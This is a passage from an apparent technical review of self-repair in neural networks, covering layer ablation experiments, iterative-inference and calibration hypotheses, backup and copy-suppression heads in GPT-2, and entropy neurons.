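Greff and colleagues raise an objection that matters more for self-repair. Deleting a block changes the input to every later block. Counting surviving paths assumes that these later blocks still work, but the ensemble view does not explain how they can. Greff and colleagues think they still work because neighbouring blocks refine the same features instead of replacing them, so after a deletion the next block receives a less refined version of the same features.

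### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

GPT-2 Small has 2¹², or 4,096, paths if we count each layer as one block, and about 17 million if we count attention and MLP layers separately. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran experiments like Veit's on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They either deleted one layer or swapped it with its neighbour, then tested the models on a million tokens from The Pile without further training.

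Lad and colleagues report that the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token after the researchers deleted or swapped layers. Most of the damage came from changing the first and last few layers, while the middle layers tolerated both changes well. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, causing it to spread its probability over very many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, although the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

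Path counting helps explain why swapping was milder than deletion for middle layers. A path can take four routes through two neighbouring layers: skip both, use only the first, use only the second, or use both. Deleting one layer removes two of these routes. Swapping the layers changes only the route through both, because they now act in the opposite order. This account is only approximate for real layers, for the reason Wu and colleagues give, but it agrees with the results.

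However, path counting cannot explain why the first layer is so important. Every layer lies on exactly half the paths, and on the same number of paths of each length, so if only the number of surviving paths mattered, deleting any layer would do equal damage. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the first layer is also exceptionally important in residual image networks. Lad and colleagues suggest that in a language model it acts as an extension of the embedding, turning each token's initial vector into a form that later layers can use. If so, almost every useful path has to go through it. Which layers a model can spare therefore depends on what they have learned as well as how they are connected.

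Lad and colleagues hypothesize that the middle layers are robust partly because the residual stream lets gradient descent build shallow sub-networks that work in parallel. As evidence, they cite an experiment on late neurons in GPT-2 XL that promote particular tokens. They trained simple classifiers to predict from these neurons' activity whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than those that used one, and sometimes better than the model itself, so the neurons carry partly different information about the same answer. But the researchers trained the classifiers to combine this information, so the result does not show that the model combines it in the same way.

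### How much later layers depend on earlier ones

Deletion experiments usually record only the final prediction. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and also measured how much each later layer's output changed from the intact model. They divided the norm of the change by the norm of the original output, and took the largest value over all tokens and prompts so that rare large changes would count. Most of the results come from ten school mathematics problems.

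Skipping a layer in the first half of the network substantially changed the later layers' outputs. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the final prediction about as much. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers do important but mostly independent work. The ensemble description therefore fits the second half of this model better than the first, where layers build on each other's results.

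A similar pattern appears in protein models, which process amino acid sequences instead of words. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that skipping early layers usually changed later computation more than skipping late layers did. In the largest model, with 15 billion parameters, skipping many of the layers in the second half had little effect on the layers after them. Some of the models also had a separate group of early layers with little influence.

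Weak dependence between late layers is compatible with self-repair. Suppose a late layer writes a vector of length 10, and skipping an earlier layer changes it by a vector of length 1, a relative change of 0.1. If that change raises the correct token's logit, it could still make up for much of what the skipped layer contributed. Skipping an early layer causes large changes, but these could be compensation or further damage, and the length of a change does not distinguish the two.

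Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, tested more directly whether layers act as an ensemble. They contrasted three ways a model could use depth: each layer could build more abstract features from the last, the layers could take small steps along a smooth trajectory, or many similar layers could each approximate the same transformation and average out their errors. In the third case, if the errors were independent, averaging over ℓ layers would leave a total error proportional to 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of this error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth would be proportional to 1/ℓ.

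A formula fitted to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models separates the effects of width, depth and data. In this fit, the depth term fell as ℓ to the power −1.2 ± 0.3, where ℓ is the number of layers. In Pythia-410M, most middle layers turned the residual stream by similar, modest angles for 99.6% of tokens. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees. The updates of neighbouring layers were only weakly correlated, which counts against the idea that the residual stream changes smoothly from layer to layer.

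To help separate the remaining explanations, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks of 6 to 48 blocks to imitate a random network of 128 blocks. When every block of the larger network had its own weights, the loss fell roughly as 1/ℓ, and the blocks behaved much like the middle layers of a language model. When all its blocks shared the same weights, which makes the transformation smooth, the loss eventually fell as 1/ℓ³. Liu and colleagues conclude that averaging is the likely explanation for language models, but they cannot rule out another mechanism that would produce the same pattern. They also suggest that layers may form groups with different functions and average only within each group, which would fit the dependence that Csordás and colleagues found in the first half of Llama.

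### Surviving paths do not have to respond

Like other forms of redundancy, averaging can make a model robust without any self-repair, because the surviving layers need not change what they write. The formula for self-repair shows what a response would add. For two blocks, measure each block's output by what it adds to the correct token's logit, and hold the final normalization fixed. Deleting the first block then gives

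self-repair = f₂(y₀) − f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

Self-repair is the second block's contribution without the first block, minus its contribution with it. If the blocks worked independently, self-repair would be zero. If the second block contributes 0.5 logits in the intact model and 0.9 after the first block is deleted, self-repair is 0.4. In terms of paths, the route through both blocks was lowering the logit by 0.4, and the deletion removed that effect. Self-repair therefore requires paths that oppose each other, rather than an ensemble whose members all support the same answer.

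The opposition that Patrawala and colleagues found between neighbouring layers also fits poorly with the view of a network as a committee. If layers were independent, their average similarity would be about zero, and if they shared a correction, it would tend to be positive. The residual design allows this opposition but does not require it, since GPT-2 has the same design and does not show the pattern.

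A residual stream adds contributions rather than averaging them as an ensemble does, but the final normalization makes the sum behave somewhat more like an average. Although real contributions only partly align, if ten equal ones all pointed in the same direction, losing one would not change the logit, because normalization would rescale the sum of the remaining nine to the original length.

If removing the name movers from GPT-2 Small had left the outputs of the surviving paths unchanged, the model would have had almost no preference for "Mary" in Gong and colleagues' measurements. Instead, backup heads made up most of the loss. The number of paths cannot explain this response, or why it is specific to the name movers, because an untrained copy of GPT-2 Small has just as many paths. The residual stream gives later heads access to whatever remains after an ablation, but their learned weights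 determine whether they write more, less or the same.

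## Iterative inference: later layers correct the errors that remain

Later heads could learn to respond to missing information if training makes them correct earlier layers' errors. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft answer, and each layer reduces the error that remains in it. An ablation leaves a larger error than usual, and later layers would correct part of it in the same way.

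### From rough estimates to gradient steps

Greff and colleagues proposed that neighbouring blocks in image networks refine the same features within a stage, which is a group of blocks that work at one resolution. The first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of the features, and later blocks improve it. The estimates should be right on average, so the mean of aₖ − A should be zero, where aₖ is a feature's value after block k and A is the value it is converging toward.

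Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer residual network. In the first three of its four stages, the mean error stayed close to zero and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The last stage tended to underestimate the features. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody can observe A directly. If the stage's final output is used instead, the spread would shrink even for a random walk, which gets closer to its end point as fewer steps remain.

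Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a more exact meaning. Let h be the stream before a block, F(h) the block's output, and L(h) the loss if the network's final classifier read h directly. If F(h) is small,

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h

The gradient ∂L/∂h points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the block's output points at least partly the other way, the dot product is negative and the block lowers the loss. Expanding one block after another gives

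L(final h) ≈ L(first h) + sum over blocks of F(h) · ∂L/∂h

Training lowers the left side, and it can do so by making the dot products on the right negative. Each block then resembles a step of gradient descent, except that it changes the activations for one input instead of the weights. The argument is strongest for the last block. For earlier blocks, training constrains only the sum, so one of them could temporarily raise L(h) if its output helped later blocks lower the loss further.

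Jastrzębski and colleagues tested four residual networks of 10 to 54 blocks on small photographs. The average cosine between a block's output and the gradient was negative for every block, most strongly for the higher ones. In two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the stream by up to twice its length, and removing them was catastrophic, while removing most of the higher blocks did little harm. The other two networks had extra layers between their stages, and their early blocks were less critical. They concluded that the lower blocks mainly build new representations and the higher ones mainly refine them.

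In the 54-block network, the last blocks mostly helped borderline images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would make the answer right or wrong. A truly iterative procedure should also work for more steps than it had in training, so the researchers ran the last block 20 extra times, scaling its output to keep the activations from exploding. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only 51 such images on average, so the gain was about five images out of 10,000. The loss on the test set also went up.

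### Draft answers in language models

Researchers can read a language model's draft answer at each layer with the logit lens, a 2020 technique that applies the model's final step to the stream after that layer, as though the model ended there. These predictions often make sense well before the last layer. Rushing and Nanda point out that many components build up the correct token's logit gradually, so a model can stay fairly accurate without its final layer.

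*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* added a learned adjustment for each layer and repeated Jastrzębski and colleagues' test on a language model. At every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time, and its magnitude was much larger than chance would produce in a space with so many dimensions.

The first-order expansion should work best in late layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that updates in these layers become smaller relative to the stream. They also point more in the stream's own direction, while updates in the middle layers are nearly perpendicular to it. Phi-1 is the main exception to this pattern. We would expect this alignment if the draft is usually right but too weak. Patrawala and colleagues observed adjacent layers counteracting each other in ordinary use, which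 would fit a draft that overshoots.

Self-repair requires a layer's output to depend on the size of the error, and a negative cosine does not show that it does. For example, a layer that always raised the logit for "Mary" by the same amount would lower the loss whenever "Mary" was right, but it would not raise that logit any further when the name movers were ablated.

The gradient depends on the error. If "Mary" and "John" are the only options and "Mary" leads by 3 logits, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.95, and the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −0.047. If an ablation reduces the lead to 1 logit, the slope becomes −0.27. A layer whose output was proportional to the gradient would therefore write nearly six times as much after the ablation. But no layer has access to the correct next token, so a layer can respond only to a difference between the draft prediction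 and what it can work out from the residual stream.

The reasoning can also become circular. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), which studies models that make predictions from tables of data, cites self-repair as support for iterative inference, while Rushing and Nanda use iterative inference to explain self-repair. The explanation therefore needs independent evidence, such as the behaviour of intact models or correct predictions about which ablations later layers repair.

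### A model in which each layer removes part of the error

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, turns the hypothesis into a prediction about depth. Suppose the correct token's logit has a target value and each layer removes a fraction a of the remaining error. If the error before a layer is e, the layer writes a · e and leaves (1 − a) · e. Ablating a layer with direct effect d makes the error larger by d for every layer that follows. Each of those layers removes the same fraction of the excess, so with k layers remaining,

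unrepaired loss = (1 − a)ᵏ · d

self-repair = [1 − (1 − a)ᵏ] · d

If a = 0.2 and k = 5, the later layers repair 67% of the loss, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. For example, if the logit is 5 below its target just before the ablated layer, that layer adds 1 in the intact model, and the five later layers add 2.69. After the ablation, the logit is 5 below its target instead of 4 when it reaches the later layers, and they add 3.36. The final logit therefore falls by 0.33 instead of 1.

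| Layers after the ablated one | Repair when a = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

Measurements partly agree with this. In the Chinchilla-type model, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers, and the last layers had few later components that could respond. With 16 of 32 layers remaining, 70% repair requires *a* to be only about 7%. Iterative inference also predicts almost complete repair of early layers, but this is hard to test because those layers have almost no direct effect to restore.

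Other observations do not fit this model. All heads in a layer have the same number of layers after them, so the model predicts that later layers repair the same fraction of each head's effect. Rushing and Nanda found that the fraction varied widely between heads and tokens and sometimes exceeded 1, which cannot happen in this model unless a is greater than 1. The repair they measured in the last layer comes from the final normalization, so it is not evidence against the model.

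Model size is a more serious problem. If each later layer corrected the same fraction a of the remaining error in every model, deeper models would repair more. But when Gupta and colleagues damaged name-retrieving heads by rounding their weights, Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, compensated for 45% of the loss, while Pythia-12B, which has 36, compensated for 9%. If the damaged heads were halfway through each model, a would be about 5% in the smaller model and 0.5% in the larger. Deeper models may divide the same work into smaller steps, but 50% more layers would make each step only a third smaller, which is too little to explain a roughly tenfold drop in a.

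Iterative inference does better at explaining the form of the response. It predicts that each later layer should write more in direct proportion to what is missing. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup response grew, and copy suppression had almost disappeared by the tenth head. The straight lines with negative slopes in Ahmad and colleagues' dose experiments also fit. They describe self-repair as a "gain already present before any ablation", and iterative inference would explain why training makes that gain negative. But if every component corrected errors, no slopes would be positive, and 16 of the 68 reliable slopes were. Those components supported the verdict less as the upstream signal weakened.

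### How ordinary errors could train a backup

The size of ordinary errors determines how strongly they push training to build a backup. In the toy model, where the later component adds b · (u − x), suppose x is wrong on ordinary text by a typical fraction s of the right answer u, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Then

expected loss = (1 − b)² · s² · u²

At b = 0, the slope of this loss with respect to b is −2s²u². When s is one third, this equals the slope of −0.222u² that dropout gave at a rate of 0.1. So an earlier component that is typically off by a third of its signal creates as much pressure to build a backup as dropout at that rate.

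Self-repair would then be a side effect of more accurate prediction, as Rushing and Nanda also suggest. The toy backup is linear, so if it learns from errors a third the size of the signal, it also responds correctly when the whole signal is missing. A real component might not respond correctly, because an ablation can put the residual stream in a state that no ordinary text produces.

### Heads that respond to work already done

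Rushing and Nanda describe how iterative inference could produce backup heads. An early component writes a signal that the next token should be a name. Several heads in different layers can copy names. The first one to read the signal copies a name and probably also writes a second signal that the task is complete. If an experimenter ablates that head, the residual stream still contains the first signal but not the second, so a later head can copy the name instead.

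If heads write a completion signal, a head might respond to its own output. To test this, Rushing and Nanda recorded a head's output, then ran the model again with that output added to the stream the head reads. Some heads, which they called self-repressing, had a smaller direct effect the second time. For one of these, head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium, the direct effect fell further as they scaled the added output from one to three to five times its original size. Other heads were self-reinforcing, meaning their direct effect grew, and some seemed to combine the two behaviours.

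The self-repressing heads fit the hypothesis, but the self-reinforcing ones do not, because a later head that responded this way to an earlier one would contribute less once the earlier one was gone, adding to the damage. Self-repression could also occur without any completion signal. GPT-2 normalizes the residual stream before each attention layer, so adding a long vector shrinks everything else the head reads. Repeating the test with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from normalization.

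The backup heads in GPT-2 Small provide more direct evidence. They copy names on other text but do little copying in sentences about Mary and John. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the earlier residual stream that the name movers read, the backups began to copy names in these sentences too. Both groups of heads therefore respond to the same input, and something that the model writes between them normally keeps the backups from copying. This might not be the name movers' output, because the replacement is equivalent to zeroing every attention head and MLP layer in between.

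Gupta and colleagues tested that link more narrowly. They compared fully ablating the retrieval heads with removing those heads' outputs only from the inputs of selected later heads. The full ablation increased the backup heads' direct contribution on average, while the narrower intervention left it almost unchanged or slightly lower. However, the copy-suppression heads suppressed the name less under the narrower intervention, as expected if they read it directly from the retrieval heads.

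The backups therefore seem to depend on information that reaches them through other components. This counts against the simplest version of a completion signal, which the backups would read directly from the name movers' output, and against the error-fraction model, in which each layer reads the remaining error directly from the stream. A longer chain is still possible, such as the name movers affecting an MLP layer that affects the backups.

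### Tasks that later layers do not repeat

Rushing and Nanda also give evidence against the hypothesis. They report anecdotally that models do not seem to repair induction heads or previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. They also point to complex circuits, such as the one containing the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small, which a model could not easily repeat at several depths.

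They suggest that some tasks may be so basic that the model has particular heads for them, while others may be too complex or demanding for several heads to repeat. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If researchers found no repair, they could conclude only that the task was not iterative, unless they had identified iterative tasks in advance. They could do this by checking whether heads in several layers do the same task in intact models. Later layers should then repair the loss of one of these heads more often than the loss of a head whose work no other layer does.

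Timing may explain the same exceptions, and that explanation is easier to test. An induction head uses what a previous-token head wrote in an earlier layer, so a correction arrives too late if it comes after the induction head acts. Likewise, a correction to an S-inhibition head's output has to arrive before the name movers act. Name movers write their answer near the end of the network, and the model uses it only to compute the final logits, so any later layer can still correct it. If this is right, later layers should mostly repair outputs that the model uses late.

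The formula for self-repair may also miss some cases, because previous-token and S-inhibition heads have little direct effect. For induction heads, Gong and colleagues found a weak link between growing importance and repair, so the anecdotal report may be overstated.

### Could errors in text train self-repair?

Training text contains misspellings, garbled characters and missing words. A model that learns to predict the next token despite these errors might use the same corrections when a component is missing. If so, errors in the text would be another way that training without dropout exposes a model to something like damage.

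To study how models recover from corrupted input, Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained two small transformers, with 4 and 10 attention layers and no MLP layers, to continue intact arithmetic sequences such as 2, 5, 3, 6, 4, 7. They then replaced 10% to 90% of the numbers in new sequences with zeros or other wrong numbers, always leaving the last number intact, and tested whether the models still predicted the next one. The 10-layer model was right 95% of the time when zeros replaced 10% of the numbers, 67% when they replaced 30%, and 23% when they replaced 50%.

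Garg and Beck traced where the corruption mattered by replacing activations from the corrupted run with those from a run on the intact sequence. At the first layer, a replacement at a corrupted position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as one at an uncorrupted position. By the fourth or fifth layer, replacements at uncorrupted positions had a larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all the effect was at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift when answering questions with misspelled or replaced words.

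The shift shows that information moves toward the last position, but not that later layers correct an error there. Garg and Beck compared the stream at that position in the corrupted and intact runs. When the 10-layer model answered correctly, the cosine similarity was around 0.95 at every layer. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the end. If later layers were correcting a large error, we would expect the similarity to start low and rise. The consistently high similarity when the model answered correctly suggests that little of the damage ever reached the last position.

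Garg and Beck also made 4, 6 or all 8 heads in one layer of this model at a time attend equally to every earlier position. Accuracy, averaged over the ten layers, barely changed. It was 95%, 65% and 23% at the three levels of corruption when all 8 heads were altered. Recovery therefore does not depend on the attention patterns of any single layer, but accuracy alone does not show whether other layers responded.

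Training on corrupted input can greatly improve recovery. Garg and Beck fine-tuned the 10-layer model on sequences in which zeros replaced half the numbers. Its accuracy then stayed above 50% until about 90% of the numbers were corrupted, whereas before fine-tuning it stayed above 50% only until 40% were corrupted. Its accuracy on intact sequences fell slightly, from 99.9% to 99.7%. When they instead replaced 90% of the numbers during fine-tuning, accuracy on intact sequences fell to 60%.

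Whether this ability would carry over to ablation is unclear, and Garg and Beck describe the two problems as related but distinct. A long arithmetic sequence is highly redundant, so a model whose components all work normally may be able to infer the rule from a few intact numbers. Ablation removes a component but leaves the text intact. The two kinds of damage overlap when they produce the same error inside the network. For example, a misspelled name might weaken a name mover's output. If training on such text taught a later head to compensate, that head might also respond to ablation of the name mover.

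The size of the error may limit such a transfer. Garg and Beck moved the model's activations from their intact values toward their corrupted ones and compared the resulting change in the logit with a first-order prediction. A quarter of the way there, the prediction was accurate whether or not the model recovered on the input. At the full distance, it was about eight times further off for inputs on which the model failed to recover than for those on which it recovered. Corrections that a model learns from a few misspellings may therefore fail on errors much smaller than those an ablation causes.

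The small models also cannot show that recovery develops without damage during training, because Garg and Beck trained them with dropout at a rate of 0.1. A better test would take a model trained without dropout and fine-tune one copy on intact sequences and another on corrupted ones. Researchers could then run both copies on intact sequences, ablate heads that have the same direct effect in each, and measure self-repair. If training on text with errors gives a model a general ability to correct errors, the copy fine-tuned on corrupted sequences should recover more of the lost logit.

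## Calibration: components that hold back overconfident predictions

An early layer can give the right token too little support, but it can also make the draft prediction too confident, and a later layer should then lower the leading token's logit. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that tokens it predicts with 80% probability come next 80% of the time. The calibration hypothesis is that training produces components that reduce overconfidence, and that self-repair occurs because these components suppress a prediction less when an ablation has already weakened it.

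### How the training loss penalizes overconfidence

The loss on a single prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its slope with respect to the logit of any token i is

∂loss/∂logitᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where pᵢ is the token's predicted probability and yᵢ is 1 if the token came next and 0 if it did not. Over many similar texts, the slope averages out to the predicted probability minus the actual frequency. If a model gives a token 98% on texts where it comes next 88% of the time, the average slope is 0.10, and gradient descent lowers the logit.

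Suppose two attention heads read the same evidence. The evidence justifies giving one of two possible tokens a lead of 2 logits, or a probability of 88%. Each head adds 2 logits, so the model counts the evidence twice and gives the token a probability of 98%. A later component, the suppressor, can restore the right probability by subtracting half of what the heads wrote. The table shows what happens if an experimenter ablates one of the heads.

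| | Heads | Suppressor | Lead in logits | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads, no suppressor | +4 | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| Both heads and the suppressor | +4 | −2 | 2 | 88% |
| One head and the suppressor | +2 | −1 | 1 | 73% |

The ablated head had a direct effect of 2 logits, but the lead falls by only 1, so self-repair is −1 − (−2) = 1. The model recovers half of the lost logits even though no component developed for repair during training. The suppressor actually makes the damaged model's prediction worse, because it still subtracts half of the remaining head's output, which alone would have given the token the correct probability of 88%.

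Holding back overconfident predictions is a form of hedging. Reducing the top token's lead from 4 logits to 2 adds 0.11 to the loss when that token is right and subtracts 1.89 when it is wrong. The reduction therefore lowers the average loss if the prediction is wrong more than about 5% of the time. We expect a component that does this to make many predictions slightly worse and a few much better.

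### Why not just weaken the heads?

The same gradient reaches the two heads. If each wrote 1 logit instead of 2, the model would be calibrated without a suppressor, and weight decay would favour the smaller weights. So pressure against overconfidence doesn't by itself explain why a separate suppressor exists.

A suppressor becomes useful when the right strength for a head varies from text to text. Suppose only one of the heads is active on some texts, and its evidence still justifies a lead of 2 logits. Halving both heads would then give 73% on those texts instead of the correct 88%. A later component that reads both heads could leave one head's contribution unchanged when it acts alone, and subtract 2 logits only when both are active. Two heads in the same layer could not make this adjustment themselves, because neither can read the other's output.

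This more selective suppressor would also repair more. If an experimenter ablated one head on a text where both heads were active, the suppressor would subtract nothing and the lead would stay at 2 logits, so the model would recover all of the lost support. The amount of repair depends on what the suppressor has learned from ordinary text about when heads overlap.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

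The best-understood suppressor is head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, which lowers the logit of "Mary" in sentences about Mary and John. Researchers call heads that mainly lower the model's confidence in particular tokens negative heads. They were puzzling because they seemed to favour the wrong answer on several narrow tasks. McDougall and colleagues studied 10.7 on ordinary web text instead and found that it mostly does one thing, copy suppression, in three steps:

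1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict another "love".
2. The head detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct continuation, "war", more likely.

The head's weights support this account. For 95.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the residual stream predicts the token, the head's attention weights favour an earlier copy of it over every other token. For 84.7%, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. Of the sampled cases, 80% met the criteria for all three steps.

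To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else it does. They kept its attention only to the earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' logits. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from those of the intact model, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

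effect explained = 1 − (divergence with the reduced head) / (divergence with the head's output averaged away)

The result was 76.9%, so if replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its average changed the predictions by 1 unit, using the reduced head changed them by only 0.231 units.

This figure depends on the test. Head 10.7 scored highest, but the same filters also preserved more than half of many other late heads' effects. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues calculated the head's attention only from how strongly the residual stream predicted each token. This preserved 25% of the effect, or 61% once they grouped related words such as "prison" and "prisons" and fitted an adjustment for each token. So 10.7 is mainly a copy-suppression head, but its attention also depends on information other than the current prediction.

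Suppression makes the model's predictions less certain. Head 10.7 raises their entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, whereas most heads lower it. McDougall and colleagues also scored overconfidence on a scale where 0 is perfect calibration and 1 is complete certainty in every prediction. Most heads raise this score, but 10.7 and two other negative heads lower it. McDougall and colleagues write that removing 10.7's direct effect makes the model underconfident, but this is probably a slip, since removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more confident.

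Replacing head 10.7's direct contribution with its average raises the model's loss on web text by about 0.01, so the head is useful overall. But it makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better. Many late heads also have mixed effects, so this pattern is little evidence of whether 10.7 specifically holds back overconfident predictions.

### How suppression contributes to self-repair

Copy suppression produces self-repair because of its second step. Ablating the name movers makes the model predict "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 attends less to the earlier "Mary" and lowers that token's logit less.

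McDougall and colleagues estimated how much this matters by recording each later component's contribution to the margin between "Mary" and "John" before and after ablating name movers. If these contributions are x and y, component c's share of the self-repair is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum covers all the later components. The shares of 10.7 and the other main negative head, 11.10, add up to 39%. This is similar to the share that Gupta and colleagues found for copy suppression in GPT-2 XL, about a third.

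The rest comes from other components, most visibly the backup heads. When the name movers copy a name, the weights lead backup heads to attend to it less and negative heads to attend to it more. Removing the name movers therefore makes backup heads copy "Mary" more and negative heads suppress it less. Both changes increase the margin, but the backup heads were not opposing "Mary" much before the removal.

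The two groups also seem to respond to different information. McDougall and colleagues took the change that an ablation makes in the earlier heads' output, removed the direction that raises the logit of "Mary", and passed the rest to the later heads. Most backup heads responded much as they did to the full change. These heads are therefore quieted mostly by something other than a strong prediction of "Mary", whereas a calibration mechanism would need to detect that prediction. The negative heads depended partly on the prediction and partly on other information from the name movers.

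Suppressors can also compensate for each other. Once 10.7 has lowered a token's logit, 11.10 has less to suppress, so ablating 10.7 often causes 11.10 to suppress more. McDougall and colleagues tested this by leaving 10.7's direct contribution to the logits in place but hiding its output from every later component. This raised the loss by 0.0016, about twice as much as hiding the output from every later component except 11.10, probably because 11.10 suppresses tokens that 10.7 has already suppressed when it can't read 10.7's output. The effect is tiny, but it suggests that the two heads together provide the suppression, as we would expect if training favoured a certain total amount of it.

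### Why suppression heads might form

McDougall and colleagues say they do not know why models develop these heads, but they offer three speculative theories. One is that the heads reduce overconfidence. When a token already has a probability near 1, raising its logit barely lowers the loss if the token is right, but increases the loss if it is wrong.

Another theory is that the heads counteract naive copying. A word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again, so early heads may learn to copy words indiscriminately, and later heads may learn to undo the copying where it is inappropriate. The third theory is that the heads counteract a tendency of models with tied embeddings to repeat the current token, but this cannot explain suppression in models without tied embeddings.

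The overconfidence and naive copying theories overlap, since indiscriminate copying would make a model too confident in the copied words. But if the problem is overconfidence, a model should suppress any token it predicts too strongly, whereas if the problem is copying, it should suppress copied tokens even when their probability is modest. Head 10.7 suppresses only tokens that appear in the text, which seems to favour the copying theory. However, its mechanism requires an earlier copy of the token to attend to, so it could not suppress other tokens even if that would improve calibration.

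Head 10.7 also does little to suppress function words such as "of" and "the". McDougall and colleagues point out that this fits all three theories. The model may be less confident about these words, and they are no more likely to appear in a text because they have already appeared in it. Their output vectors are also short, so tied embeddings would only slightly push the model to repeat them.

Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, could help explain why negative heads form. McDougall and colleagues suggest finding the texts on which a negative head helps most as it forms, and checking whether the model was already giving the wrong token a probability near 1. They also suggest checking whether these heads form at the same time as copying. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), copying heads in a small model already did harm at step 1,800 of training, but the suppressor heads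 became reliably helpful only at step 6,000.

Knowing what a head does in a trained model would not establish why it formed. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 often lowers the logits of related words as well as exact copies, such as "wrapping" after "Wrap". They note that the head may have developed this ability after it formed, for unrelated reasons. The same could be true of its effect on calibration.

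### Erasure by MLP layers and neurons

Calibration pressure should also affect tokens that do not appear in the text. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers in the Chinchilla-type model reduce the logit of the top-ranked token, which may be an example. Copy suppression cannot explain this effect in the prompt about Honus Wagner's sport, because the answer, "baseball", does not appear in the prompt.

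Tracking the top-ranked token should make it easier to find components that support that token than ones that oppose it, so the opposition from late MLP layers fits the calibration hypothesis well. McGrath and colleagues also chose prompts that the model could complete correctly, so these layers were lowering the logits of correct answers. Hedging would increase the loss on such easy prompts, but would compensate by reducing it on texts where the model was equally confident and wrong.

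McGrath and colleagues suggest a different function, which they call memory management. The residual stream has limited room, so late layers might clear out information that the model no longer needs. Both accounts predict opposition that weakens after an ablation. Comparing predictions with the same logit but different reliability could distinguish them. Calibration predicts more erasure where the model is more often wrong, whereas there is no obvious reason for memory management to depend on the error rate.

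Rushing and Nanda traced erasure to individual neurons, the units inside an MLP layer that each write in one fixed direction. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where that layer did the most repair. On most of these tokens, the neuron that contributed most to the repair opposed the correct token in the intact model and opposed it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually supported the correct token, so measurements of whole layers can miss neurons that oppose it.

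A few neurons can produce much of this repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most helpful neuron in the last layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens where that effect was largest. But the neurons involved vary from text to text. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in a final layer change by small amounts that largely cancel out, so erasure by a few neurons accounts for only part of the change in that layer.

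A component that opposes an earlier one in the intact model does not always produce self-repair when the earlier one is ablated. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a later component cancels 70% of an earlier one's output, and repair occurs only because the later component responds to that output. If both components instead responded independently to the same word in the text, ablating the earlier one would leave the later one's output unchanged, and there would be no self-repair.

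Rushing and Nanda use the term erasure only when the later component depends causally on the earlier one. Calibration does not require this dependence. If a certain word usually makes a model overconfident, a component could correct for this by responding to the word itself. The calibration hypothesis therefore explains why models contain opposing components, but not why those components track the output of others. The most likely reason is that the strength of a prediction is a better sign of overconfidence than any single word.

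### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons affect confidence without suppressing any particular token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies entropy neurons, which are in the last MLP layer and write unusually long vectors that barely affect the logits directly. Weight decay penalizes such large weights, so the neurons probably do something useful.

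Entropy neurons work through the final normalization. In GPT-2 Small, a matrix turns the 768 dimensions of the residual stream into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the stream have almost no effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. Their output increases the stream's norm, so the final normalization divides the whole stream by a larger factor. This shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less confident, usually without changing which token it ranks first.

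Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this by setting each neuron to its average activation, once with the normalization factor free to change and once with it fixed. Normalization accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B.

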